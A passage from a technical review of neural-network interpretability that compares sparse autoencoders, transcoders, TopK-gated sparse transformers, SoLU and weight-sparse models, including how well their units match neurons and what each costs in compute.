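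The baselines are also only partly random. When the decoder is fixed, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active. When the decoder can move, a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can have a cosine of up to 0.6 with some other, learned direction. But tightening the limit to 0.95, which lowers that maximum to about 0.31, reduced the editing score only to 0.681, so learned directions can't account for most of the score. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of autoencoders. They suggest that anyone who proposes a new autoencoder should show that it clearly beats such baselines.

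### Transcoder latents that are neurons

The ST test suggests that transcoders recover a model's own neurons better than autoencoders do. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders for ordinary dense models also recover neurons. They compared every latent with every neuron for 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They counted positive and negative activations of a neuron as separate units, because neurons in these models can take either sign. A latent matches a neuron if its encoder and decoder directions both have a high cosine with that neuron's input and output directions, usually above 0.6 or 0.7.

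In the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, matching latents made up 6% of the dictionary for the smallest model and 37% for the largest. They were active much more often than other latents, so they accounted for 58% of all activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. Early layers had few matches.

The matching latents also make up much of what survives a change of random starting weights. The table compares pairs of TopK transcoders for one layer of Gemma 3 4B:

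| Latents per transcoder | Found in both runs | Match a neuron | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 262,144 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| About 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Of a million latents, only about 22,000 appeared in both runs, roughly as many as the layer's 20,480 neuron signs. Enlarging the dictionary therefore mostly added latents that depend on the random initialization. This may be less true of JumpReLU transcoders, which had a substantial number of repeatable latents that didn't match any neuron.

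Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the original layer, which show how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The similarity was about 0.3, both with all the latents and with only those that match neurons. With only the other latents, it was about 0.05. The transcoder's agreement with the layer was thus fairly low, and most of it came from neurons the transcoder had rediscovered.

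The rediscovered neurons affect the model's behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of latents that match a known group of arithmetic neurons cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, however, a matching latent was typically active only about a third as often as its neuron. Since neurons are easiest to interpret when they are most active, a transcoder may be useful simply because it drops their weaker, more confusing activations. Transcoders also found things that no single neuron represented. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best transcoder latent contained the right phrase 76% of the time, compared with almost never for the best neuron.

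### A known unit can still be polysemantic

Researchers can directly identify which built-in sparse units produced an output. The ST's active neurons account for the whole output of each MLP layer, and anyone who examines the same model will find the same neurons. A dense model's neurons can be identified just as exactly, but many of them have several meanings. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", Shabalin and Piotrowski found three polysemantic neurons active in one layer and none that responded only to red. Some transcoder latents, each combining two to four neurons, did respond only to red, so the fitted units were easier to understand than the model's own neurons here.

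TopK training could also give the model's own neurons gaps like those caused by feature absorption. The ST can use only eight neurons per layer, so a neuron for "Lily" that also adds the direction for female characters would free one of the eight for another use. A general neuron for female characters might then not activate on her name. The gap would be part of how the model works rather than an error in describing it, but someone relying on the general neuron to find female characters would still miss Lily.

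Knowing all the neurons also doesn't give a complete list of concepts. A concept can be spread over several neurons, or attention can carry it through the ST's dense residual stream without any MLP neuron representing it. The ST's average AutoInterp score of 0.866 is also consistent with many neurons having more than one meaning.

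## Does TopK training change what a model learns?

A TopK gate can affect what a model learns because it is part of the model during training, whereas a sparse autoencoder is fitted to a model that is already trained and frozen. Ideally, a model with a gate would learn the same things as a dense model and give each of them its own neuron. Bricken and colleagues tried to build such models before they turned to autoencoders, and concluded that the usual training loss discourages this use of neurons.

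### Why one neuron may serve two features

Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and two equally common features, A and B, that never occur together. Each feature determines the next token. When the neuron is off, the model assigns equal probability to N tokens, because the neuron is also off in many other contexts.

If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has a loss of ln N on B:

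average loss = (0 + ln N)/2 = (ln N)/2

If the neuron is on for both, the model can't tell A from B, so it gives each of the two tokens a probability of one half:

average loss = ln 2

Sharing the neuron between the two features gives a lower loss whenever the vocabulary has more than 4 tokens. With the TopK LM's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the loss is 0.69 nats if the neuron represents both features and 5.19 nats if it represents only one.

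This version depends on the even guess, because if the off state covered only B, the model could predict B's token whenever the neuron was off. Bricken and colleagues use an example with four equally common features, in which the model also learns what to predict when the neuron is off. If the neuron serves one feature, the model has to guess among three tokens when it is off, and the loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82 nats. If it serves two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

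The same reasoning extends to any number of features. With M equally common features and a neuron that is on for m of them,

loss = (m/M) ln m + ((M − m)/M) ln(M − m),

which is lowest when m is half of M. With 100 features, a neuron for a single feature gives a loss of 4.55 nats and a neuron for 50 features gives 3.91. An on-off neuron carries the most information when it is on half the time, whereas a neuron with one narrow meaning is nearly always off.

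Neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, so that features could not be represented as combinations of neurons, and still found polysemantic neurons. They concluded that changes to the architecture can't produce a fully monosemantic language model.

Autoencoders largely avoid the problem because they minimise squared error instead of cross-entropy. Suppose one latent has to reconstruct the vector (1, 0) for feature A and (0, 1) for feature B, the two features are equally common, and the output is (0, 0) when the latent is off. If the latent is active only for A, the error is 0 on A and 1 on B, an average of 0.5. If it is active for both, the best output is (0.5, 0.5), which also gives an average error of 0.5. If A instead accounts for 80% of the inputs, using the latent only for A is better,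 with an average error of 0.2 compared with 0.32.

### How far do extra neurons weaken the objection?

The argument relies on there being fewer neurons than features. Suppose there are 100 equally common features and exactly one neuron is active at a time. With 10 neurons, each covers ten features, and the loss is ln 10, or 2.30 nats. With 50 neurons, each covers two, and the loss is 0.69 nats. With 100 neurons, each feature can have its own and the loss is zero, so making two features share a neuron would only raise it.

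Real text has no fixed list of features, and some features are so rare that a model may never have a separate neuron for them. Suppose A is 100 times as common as B, and B has no neuron of its own. If B shares A's neuron, the loss on A rises by only 0.01 nats, while the loss on B falls from 10.37 nats (an even guess among 32,000 tokens) to 4.62, so sharing is clearly better. Widening a layer should give more features their own neurons, but the rarest would probably still share.

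TopK models also differ from the example in ways that make sharing easier. When several neurons are active at once, a second neuron can show whether a shared one stands for A or B. TopK neurons also keep their values, so one neuron can represent different features at different levels of activation. One unit in the bracket-counting circuit of Gao and colleagues has three distinct levels, for tokens outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

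The calculation alone therefore can't predict how interpretable a TopK model's neurons will be. The Sparse Transformer (ST) scored 0.866 on AutoInterp, while a dense model with the same loss scored 0.605, so cross-entropy training can produce mostly interpretable neurons if the layer is wide and the gate is strict. This result is consistent with the narrower claim that no language model will be fully monosemantic.

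A better test would vary the width. If scarcity causes polysemantic neurons, sparse models with fewer neurons should have lower AutoInterp scores at the same k. Korznikov and colleagues published a score for only one of the 28 models they trained with a gate, but they released all of them, so anyone could run this test now.

### SoLU and what it may have hidden

Anthropic researchers had tried a gentler way to encourage sparse activations a year before the objection appeared. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function in the MLP layers with

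SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x),

where the multiplication is entry by entry. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. SoLU turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02), so the large activations suppress the small ones. It turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so a pattern spread evenly over many neurons shrinks. Unlike TopK, it never sets a positive value exactly to zero.

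SoLU alone made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but the models predicted only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step after SoLU removed this disadvantage. In models of up to about 50 billion parameters, the loss was then usually within 0.01 nats of the ordinary model's.

Elhage and colleagues examined 60 neurons per model for one or two minutes each, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share was 42% with SoLU and 33% without, a difference of only about five neurons. The larger model may have represented concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes, or SoLU may simply work less well in deep models.

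The LayerNorm step may also have let the model keep features that SoLU was supposed to discourage. If a feature is spread over many neurons, SoLU makes all of its activations small, but LayerNorm can scale them up again before the next matrix uses them. Later layers can then still read the feature, while a person who looks only at strong activations will miss it. Elhage and colleagues therefore warn that SoLU may have made some features clearer by hiding others. They still considered SoLU an improvement, because it let them understand more neurons.

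They later became more pessimistic about their test as well. A neuron's strongest activations can have one clear meaning even if its weaker ones don't, especially when the model's design encourages this.

TopK prevents features from being hidden this way, because no later step can rescale an activation of zero. Features can still be hidden in the weaker of the k values that the gate keeps, or in parts of the model without a gate. The ST's AutoInterp score might miss them, because Korznikov and colleagues sampled the active test texts in proportion to activation strength, so weak activations counted for less.

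### Different solutions with the same loss

The 2022 toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues are the clearest evidence that the same task can have both polysemantic and monosemantic solutions. The networks had to recover 512 features from 64 numbers, and they reached the same loss with either kind of solution. The more monosemantic ones, trained at high learning rates, also had more negative biases. A neuron's bias is the constant added to its input before ReLU. A negative bias lets the neuron's own feature activate it but blocks weak interference from other features.

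Jermyn and colleagues used this to steer training by starting every bias near −1. No neuron was active at first, so there was no gradient, but they slowly shrank the biases towards zero until neurons began to activate. The networks then reached highly monosemantic solutions even at low learning rates. An L1 penalty on the activations achieved similar results but raised the loss when it was too strong.

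The results also fit the idea that a shortage of neurons encourages features to share them. With 256 to 512 neurons, networks that started with negative biases had slightly higher losses than the other networks. With more than 512 neurons, and therefore more neurons than features, they had slightly lower losses. Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that polysemantic neurons compensate for a network having too few neurons.

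Even the most monosemantic networks kept some polysemantic neurons. The main experiment had 65, one more than the number of inputs, and they mainly adjusted the network's confidence in its output. Monosemantic neurons became less common as more features occurred at once, and almost none remained when the average number of active features was about twice the number of inputs.

These networks minimised squared error, so results from them don't address the objection about cross-entropy. Jermyn and Schiefer were among the researchers who later raised that objection.

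In the experiment where sparsity made the networks worse, Jermyn and colleagues removed connections at random before training and never restored them, to reduce the compute that extra neurons required. Removing even a modest share of the connections raised the loss so much that dense layers did better for the same compute. The experiment did not test TopK, which leaves every connection in place and chooses neurons separately for each input, so it doesn't permanently cut a neuron off from information it may need.

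### Compressing the ST's neurons into a dense layer

If dense and sparse models learn the same features, a dense neuron should look like a mixture of several sparse ones. Korznikov and colleagues looked for such mixtures in the layer of 1,024 dense neurons they had trained to copy one of the ST's 8,192-neuron layers. The copy was close, with a normalised error of 0.078.

To link the two layers, Korznikov and colleagues averaged each dense neuron's activation over the tokens on which a given sparse neuron was active. They then divided each average by the total of these averages to get that dense neuron's share of the sparse neuron. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total for a typical sparse neuron. They calculated each sparse neuron's share of a dense neuron in the same way.

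Each sparse neuron maps to about 20 dense neurons, and each dense neuron draws on about 150 sparse ones. The second number largely follows from the first, since 8,192 sparse neurons with 20 links each have 163,840 links in total, or 160 for each of the 1,024 dense neurons. The first number is more informative because it shows that sparse neurons are not spread over hundreds of dense ones. A random baseline did not show the same concentration.

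The weights give more independent evidence, because Korznikov and colleagues did not use them to find the links. For each dense neuron, they averaged the weight vectors of the sparse neurons linked to it, giving stronger links more weight:

ŵ_j = Σ b(i | j) · w_i,

where w_i is the weight vector of sparse neuron i and b(i | j) is its share of dense neuron j. The cosine similarity between this average and the dense neuron's actual weight vector was typically 0.60, compared with about 0.15 when they shuffled the links. The result held for both input and output weights. A cosine of 0.60 means that the average accounts for about 36% of the squared length of the actual vector, since 0.60² = 0.36. Dense neurons are therefore partly mixtures of the sparse ones, but most of their weights still need another explanation.

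Korznikov and colleagues also report that sparse neurons that tend to be active together have more dense neurons in common. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the difference between two sparse neurons' shares averaged about 0.29 for pairs that were often active together and 0.44 for pairs that tended not to be.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. If two sparse neurons are active on many of the same tokens, their averages include many of the same dense activations and will be similar however the dense layer stores the two features. Toy models of superposition also suggest the opposite pattern, because features that rarely occur together interfere less when they share neurons.

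The experiment shows that a dense layer can compute roughly the same thing as the ST's layer, in a form that is harder to read, but this dense layer only copied the ST. Korznikov and colleagues also trained ordinary dense models on the same stories in the same order. Comparing those models' features with the ST's neurons would be a fairer test of whether dense models learn the same features by themselves.

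### Following one neuron through training

Built-in sparse units also make it easier to see when a model learns something. Takahashi and colleagues followed coordinate 894 of the 24-layer TopK LM, which they had labelled "work", through checkpoints saved during training. For roughly the first 1,000 steps, or about a billion tokens, it responded selectively to "work" only in the lower layers. This selective response then spread to nearly all layers. On average, the most selective units of the last gated layer also became more selective as training continued.

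The first signs of the "work" unit appeared while the gate was still mostly open. The gate closes gradually over the first 4,000 steps, and at step 1,000 the values outside the top 64 still had 75% of their size. The unit therefore can't have first gained its meaning from strict sparsity, which may still have helped that meaning spread or last.

Some of the spread between layers probably comes from the residual stream, which can carry a large value through many layers without any of them having to detect "work" again. The test also measured only the response to one word, though steering with this unit suggests that its meaning is somewhat broader. Takahashi and colleagues traced only this unit in detail.

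Tracing features through training is harder with autoencoders because researchers usually fit a new one, with different latents, to each saved version of the model. They can try to match latents across autoencoders, but they may then mistake a change in the autoencoder for a change in the model.

Researchers can do this kind of tracing without TopK, because an MLP neuron in a dense model also keeps its position throughout training. TopK makes the neuron more likely to have a single meaning worth following. The ST would allow a direct comparison, because Korznikov and colleagues released versions of their sparse and dense models from every 10% of training.

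### When does sparsity become too strong?

Making activations sparser doesn't always make a model easier to interpret. In their weight-sparse transformers, Gao and colleagues varied the share of active units while keeping the total and non-zero weight counts fixed. They judged the models by prediction loss and the size of the circuits needed for 20 simple coding tasks. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between the two, but models with too much predicted worse than others with circuits of the same size.

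The best level of activation sparsity probably differs by design. The weight-sparse models usually keep one activation in four, while the ST keeps one neuron in 1,024 and its neurons are still mostly interpretable. But the ST has gates only in its very wide MLP layers, whereas the weight-sparse models have them at nearly every step. Strict gates at so many steps may leave too few active units to do the task simply, though Gao and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

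Longer training can also make circuits larger, as it generally did in the weight-sparse models, even though it improved their prediction loss. In the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, by contrast, monosemantic neurons kept appearing after the loss had almost stopped falling, probably because the networks were still learning rare features. A language model has far more left to learn than a toy network after its first useful circuits appear, and further training may enlarge those circuits instead of creating new ones.

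Gao and colleagues also suggest that a little superposition within small groups of units may be useful to a model regardless of the constraint. More capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

### Do findings transfer to dense models?

Even if we could interpret every neuron of a sparse model, the results would be of limited use if dense models worked differently. At least one comparison suggests that TopK changes what a model learns and not just how it stores what it learns. A TopK LM did far worse on ARC-Easy than a narrower dense model with almost the same loss on web text, though the difference in width may be part of the cause.

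Gao and colleagues found more similarity between their weight-sparse and dense models. Mostly the same tokens were hard to predict for both, and their losses on individual tokens correlated about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points.

This is only weak evidence that the models use the same methods. Some tokens are hard for almost any model to predict, such as a freely chosen variable name, and others are easy, such as the closing bracket after a simple function call. Two models could do badly on the same hard tokens and still predict the easy ones in different ways.

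The weight-sparse model and dense models of similar ability both miss a closing bracket in long lists. The weight-sparse model's bracket circuit relies on an average, which long lists dilute. If two open brackets each contribute 1, the average is 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over a hundred.

The dense models may well use a similar average, but this result doesn't prove it. Attention always produces weighted averages, so different circuits could lose a signal in long texts in similar ways. Gao and colleagues also predicted that an unmatched open bracket in a comment before the list would raise the average and make the model close too many brackets, and the sparse model did make this second mistake. Testing dense models for it would help, because they should make both mistakes if they use the same method.

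These circuits may also describe the sparse models incorrectly. A later replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but found evidence that the circuits don't match the models' "true computations". Removing units until only a small circuit is left can produce a circuit that does the task without showing how the full model does it. If that happened here, similar behaviour in a dense model would be even weaker evidence about its circuits.

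Sparse models may still help researchers decide what to look for in ordinary models. Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress in understanding neurons in the early MLP layers of ordinary models, but quickly understood many of those in SoLU models. Some of these neurons combined word pieces into words or distinguished the German, Dutch and Afrikaans uses of "die". In late layers, they found neurons that turned words back into pieces, such as one that responded to "st" and raised the probability of "rag", as in "stragglers". They did not check systematically whether ordinary models have the same kinds of neurons, but researchers could now search for them.

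Gao and colleagues hope to do this on a larger scale, with a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020. They think it plausible that sparse and dense models of all sizes share types of circuit. They have also trained a sparse model to match a particular dense one layer by layer, which would make transfer less uncertain. One of the researchers behind the weight-sparse models writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a new model is a downside they accept in return for very clean circuits.

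Autoencoders don't have this transfer problem, because researchers fit them to the deployed model itself. Their latents may be incomplete or combine several features, but researchers can test any latent directly by changing it and watching what the model does. Even if researchers know the ST's neurons exactly, they still have to test whether a finding about the ST holds in a deployed model. Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B without training a new model or an autoencoder, which suggests that dense models already contain some of the sparse structure that TopK training is meant to create.

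## What does each cost in compute, and can a trained model be made sparse?

A TopK gate cuts the number of active neurons far more than it cuts computation. The model has to compute every value to find the k largest before the gate sets the rest to zero, so only the steps after the gate need less computation.

### The cost of finding eight neurons

Most of the work in an MLP layer consists of multiply-adds, each of which multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. In the Sparse Transformer (ST) of Korznikov and colleagues, the residual stream has 256 dimensions and each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, at most eight of them active. For each token, the layer needs

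256 × 8,192 = 2,097,152 multiply-adds before the gate

8 × 256 = 2,048 multiply-adds after it.

The dense model with the same loss has 1,024 neurons per layer and needs 2 × 256 × 1,024 = 524,288 multiply-adds per layer. The ST's layer therefore stores eight times as many weights but takes only four times as much computation, because the ST can skip nearly all of its second matrix. Skipping can save only about half of the computation in a layer like this, however small k is.

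Attention takes the same amount of compute in both models. If we count the attention weight matrices, a whole ST layer needs about three times as many multiply-adds as a dense one.

In principle, the gap is smaller during training, because only eight neurons per layer of the ST receive any gradient, and computing gradients normally takes about twice as much work as making the prediction. Counting both prediction and gradients, the ST's MLP layer needs about 2.1 million multiply-adds per token, compared with about 1.6 million for the dense one. In practice, GPUs (the chips that run most language models) can rarely skip scattered zeros at full speed.

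Selecting the largest values also takes time. Gao and colleagues, whose weight-sparse transformers have gates at nearly every step, found that selection took a significant part of the running time. The standard software sorts the values, which is slow. They got large speedups by searching for the right threshold instead, guessing one, counting how many values lie above it, and adjusting the guess.

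### Avoiding the full scan

Mixture-of-experts routing, which MoE-X uses, computes only some of a layer's neurons. If the ST's 8,192 neurons were split into eight experts of 1,024, a simple router could score the experts with 8 × 256 = 2,048 multiply-adds and select two. Computing the 2,048 neurons in those two experts would take another 524,288 multiply-adds, so the layer would need about as much compute as the dense one.

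The drawback is that the largest values in the chosen experts may not be the largest in the whole layer. A neuron in an expert that wasn't chosen can't activate, even if the concept it represents is present.

Smaller experts allow finer control over which neurons run on each token. Cetin and colleagues mention a design called PEER, which has over a million experts of one neuron each, 99.99% of them inactive on any token. PEER selects experts using product keys. Each neuron has a key, a vector that the model compares with the token, and each key combines one of about 1,000 first halves with one of about 1,000 second halves. A key's score is the sum of its halves' scores, so the model needs to compare the token with only about 2,000 half-keys instead of a million whole keys. Cetin and colleagues object that such designs require substantial changes to how transformers are usually trained.

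### Faster code for sparse neurons

Cetin and colleagues kept the ordinary architecture and wrote new kernels, the small programs that run on a GPU, for their models trained with ReLU and an L1 penalty. These models use the gated MLP layer found in most recent language models:

output = (ReLU(xW_g) ⊙ xW_u) W_d,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If a neuron's gate value ReLU(xW_g) is zero, its other value doesn't matter, so the kernels skip that neuron's weights in both W_u and W_d. They still compute the gate values in full. At most two thirds of the layer's multiply-adds can disappear this way, compared with half in a layer without gates. The measurements agree with this, since a 1.5-billion-parameter model ran 17.9% faster with gated layers and 11.2% faster without them.

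The difficulty is finding the non-zero values without losing the time saved by skipping the zeros. A GPU computes a large matrix in rectangular tiles. Older sparse formats collect the non-zero values from a whole row, which means waiting for every tile in that row. The new format packs the non-zero values within each tile as soon as the tile is ready, and a second kernel processes only the neurons with non-zero values. This works because ReLU treats each value separately. TopK would probably need an extra step, because it has to compare values from different tiles before discarding any.

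The table compares sparse models with models of the same size trained without the penalty:

| Parameters | Speed in use | Energy per token | Training speed | Peak training memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +17.0% | −11.8% | −1.5% | −19.2% |
| 1 billion | +18.1% | −14.6% | +7.1% | −25.5% |
| 1.5 billion | +18.8% | −15.0% | +11.6% | −28.1% |
| 2 billion | +20.5% | −17.0% | +21.9% | +22.3% |

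The gains grew with model size, partly because the larger models were sparser. The largest averaged 24 active neurons per layer, compared with 39 in the smallest. The largest sparse model used more memory than its baseline only because it processed more text at a time, which probably also explains part of its increase in training speed.

These gains are much smaller than you would expect from the number of skipped operations. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, about 29 of 5,632 neurons per layer are active, so nearly two thirds of the MLP computation disappears. If MLP layers took 80% of a model's computation, that reduction would more than double its speed. Moderate sparsity brings no gain. ReLU with no penalty left 911 neurons active per layer, and the kernels made that model slower.

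The choice of baseline also matters, because most recent models use a smooth activation function called SiLU instead of ReLU. At 1.5 billion parameters, the SiLU model had a loss of 2.240 nats, compared with 2.297 for the sparse model, so the sparse model's perplexity was about 6% higher. Some developers might accept that for a model that runs 18% faster.

### Why sparse weights cost so much more

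Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. The estimate applies to sparse weights, not to TopK alone. The ST's weights are dense, so a GPU can multiply them efficiently.

GPUs do most of their arithmetic in units called Tensor Cores, which multiply whole blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, these can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the chip's other units. When the non-zero weights are scattered, nearly every block contains some, so the GPU has to either multiply the zeros too or use the slower units. In tests by Gao and colleagues, the slower units were faster overall only when fewer than 1% of the weights were non-zero.

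Tensor Cores can use zeros to speed up computation only when at least two weights in every group of four are zero. This at most doubles the speed, which is little help for a model in which only one weight in a thousand is non-zero.

Training also requires calculating an update for every weight, including those then set to zero, because the procedure has to find the largest weights after each step. The optimiser, which makes these updates, stores running averages for every weight too. Gao and colleagues doubt that special hardware could close the gap, because sending each weight separately to the right place takes up space on the chip. They conclude that training interpretable frontier models this way will be infeasible.

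### What a suite of autoencoders costs

Covering more of a model with sparse autoencoders takes more compute, because each site needs its own autoencoder. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google (2024) released autoencoders for every layer and sub-layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for some layers of the 27B model. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers with three sites each (attention output, MLP output and residual stream), so it requires 78 autoencoders for each dictionary size.

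Each autoencoder for this model's residual stream was trained on 4 billion tokens if it had about 16,000 latents, 8 billion if it had 32,000 to 524,000, and 16 billion if it had a million, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026).

Autoencoders also have to compute every latent to find the active ones. Activation vectors in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 numbers, so an encoder with 16,384 latents needs about 38 million multiply-adds per token. With a million latents, it needs about 2.4 billion, roughly as many as running the whole language model takes.

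Google DeepMind (2024) reports that the full collection took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations. Lieberum and colleagues say that such costs limit research outside industry. The Gemma 3 models required a new collection because an autoencoder's latents fit only the activations it was trained on. McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders and transcoders for all layers of five Gemma 3 models, using about 110 petabytes of storage and training over a trillion parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025).

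Researchers with a narrower question, such as Delisle and Tan, can use far less compute by fitting small autoencoders to a single layer of each model.

For a widely used model, autoencoders probably take less compute overall. Fitting them takes a fraction of the compute of one training run, and using the model takes no extra compute unless an autoencoder runs alongside it, for example to monitor it. A sparse model's extra computation recurs with every token. But the sparse units come with each new model, so nobody has to fit them again, though someone still has to work out what they mean. Studying a dense model's own neurons, as Arora and colleagues did, adds no training compute.

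### Making a trained model's attention sparse

Another option is to make a trained dense model sparse, which avoids the compute needed to train a sparse one from scratch. But this can change how the model works, so an explanation of the sparse model may not apply to the original.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this for attention, leaving the MLP neurons dense. In ordinary attention, every token takes at least a little information from every earlier one. Draye and colleagues added an on-off gate for each pair of tokens in each attention head. The gate is open with probability

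σ(q_i · k_j),

where q_i and k_j are the vectors that attention already uses to compare the two tokens, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If three pairs have dot products of 3, 0 and −5, their gates open with probabilities of about 0.95, 0.50 and 0.01, so the expected number of open gates is 1.46.

Further training then minimises

Σ (expected number of open gates) + λ(loss − τ),

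where τ is the highest acceptable prediction loss. If the loss rises above τ, λ increases and training puts more weight on prediction. If the loss falls below τ, λ decreases and training closes more gates.

| Model | Original loss (nats) | Target loss (nats) | Open gates | Training time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% | 7 days |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% | 14 days |

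Both models finished within 0.01 nats of their targets. Those targets allow perplexity to rise by about 2% and 4%, although the paper's summary describes this as keeping the original loss. The increase is small given that more than 99% of the connections were removed. In GPT-2, a head reading 64 tokens has 2,080 possible connections and uses about five. TopK would not suit this model, because even k = 1 would force every token to keep a connection in every head.

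The circuits also became smaller. In the sparse version of GPT-2, 9 attention heads accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer when it copied a letter from earlier in a sequence, compared with 61 in the original. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections. Draye and colleagues also fitted cross-layer transcoders to both versions of GPT-2. Tracing how one latent influences another through attention took minutes in the sparse version and hours in the original. They thought training transcoders for OLMo-7B would take too much compute, so its MLP layers remain hard to interpret.

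The resulting explanation describes the new sparse model, not the original. On two tasks, only 40% to 50% of the most important heads in the sparse GPT-2 were also among the most important in the original. Individual connections overlapped by 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues accept this because they wanted a simpler model, not a copy of the old circuits. The explanation would apply to the model people use if a company deployed the sparse version, but if it kept the original, the circuits would be little more than suggestions about where to look.

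The gates don't make the model faster, because it still has to compare every pair of tokens to decide which gates to open.

### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues tried to explain an existing dense model by training a weight-sparse model alongside it. Before every attention and MLP layer, a bridge connects the two models, with an encoder that maps the dense model's activations to the sparse model's and a decoder that maps them back. Each bridge is therefore a kind of sparse autoencoder whose latents are also the sparse model's activations.

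Part of the training loss measures how accurately the bridges translate in both directions. Another part comes from hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other. It penalises the sparse model if the predictions from these runs differ from the dense model's. Each run crosses only once, because there are 2^L ways to mix sparse and dense layers in a model with L layers, too many to try them all.

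The bridges let researchers change one understandable unit in the sparse model and make the matching change in the dense one. Suppose a unit's activation should go from 2 to −1, and the decoder direction for that unit is (0.2, 0, −0.1). The dense model's activation then changes by

−3 × (0.2, 0, −0.1) = (−0.6, 0, 0.3).

Gao and colleagues tested this twice on a four-layer dense model of Python code. In the first test, the code contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. When they changed the unit for quotation mark type as if the string had opened with a single mark, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark.

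The second test used the fact that "while True" is followed by a colon but "return True" is not. In the sparse model, one unit was strongly negative throughout lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", all of which should end in a colon. When the code ended in "return True", Gao and colleagues moved this unit towards its value for "while True". The dense model became more likely to add a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

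Here the sparse model is used to explain the original dense one. The edits show that the translated directions affect the dense model's output in the expected way. They don't show that the dense model computes its answer with the same circuit, since an ordinary autoencoder latent can also change a model's output without revealing how the model uses it. Two hand-picked edits are also too few to show how often the bridges work.

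Sparse weights still take a lot of compute to train when bridges are used. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the compute by training the bridged model only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. This would leave most of the dense model unexplained, but might be enough for a specific safety question.

### Distilling one MLP layer

Replacing a single layer takes less compute. In distillation, a new "student" layer learns to reproduce the original layer's outputs from the same inputs. Giving the student more neurons and an L1 penalty should encourage it to do the same computation with sparse, readable units.

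In an early attempt on a two-layer model trained on children's stories, the student layer had four times as many neurons as the original, but its error was more than three times that of an autoencoder with the same number of units. About 29% of the student's neurons were near-copies of the original neurons, roughly one for each. These copies contributed most of the layer's output and were just as polysemantic as the originals. The other neurons were easier to interpret, though still less so than the autoencoder's latents. A stronger sparsity penalty at first increased these other neurons' share of the output, but then neurons began to die and the error rose further.

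This doesn't rule out the approach, because such a student is essentially a transcoder, and later transcoders, including the one for the ST, have done much better. Another informal experiment used a dense four-layer story model and a stronger penalty. Replacing one MLP layer with a sparse student raised the loss by only 0.05 to 0.13 nats, and almost all the live neurons seemed interpretable. The results evidently depend a lot on the details of training.

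A student can also be a sparse mixture of experts. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) reports that such a student can closely approximate the middle MLP layer of trained models such as Pythia-410M while using only some of its parameters on each token. The approximation was better and took less compute when the router first compressed its input to a shorter vector. This suggests that some dense layers already work in a way that suits routing that takes little compute, although the neurons inside each expert could still be polysemantic.

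With distillation, the units being explained belong to the student layer. They explain the original layer only to the extent that both layers compute the same thing in the same way, and matching outputs are evidence only that they compute roughly the same thing. If the student permanently replaces the original layer, its units become part of the working model, but the result is a new model with its own loss and errors.
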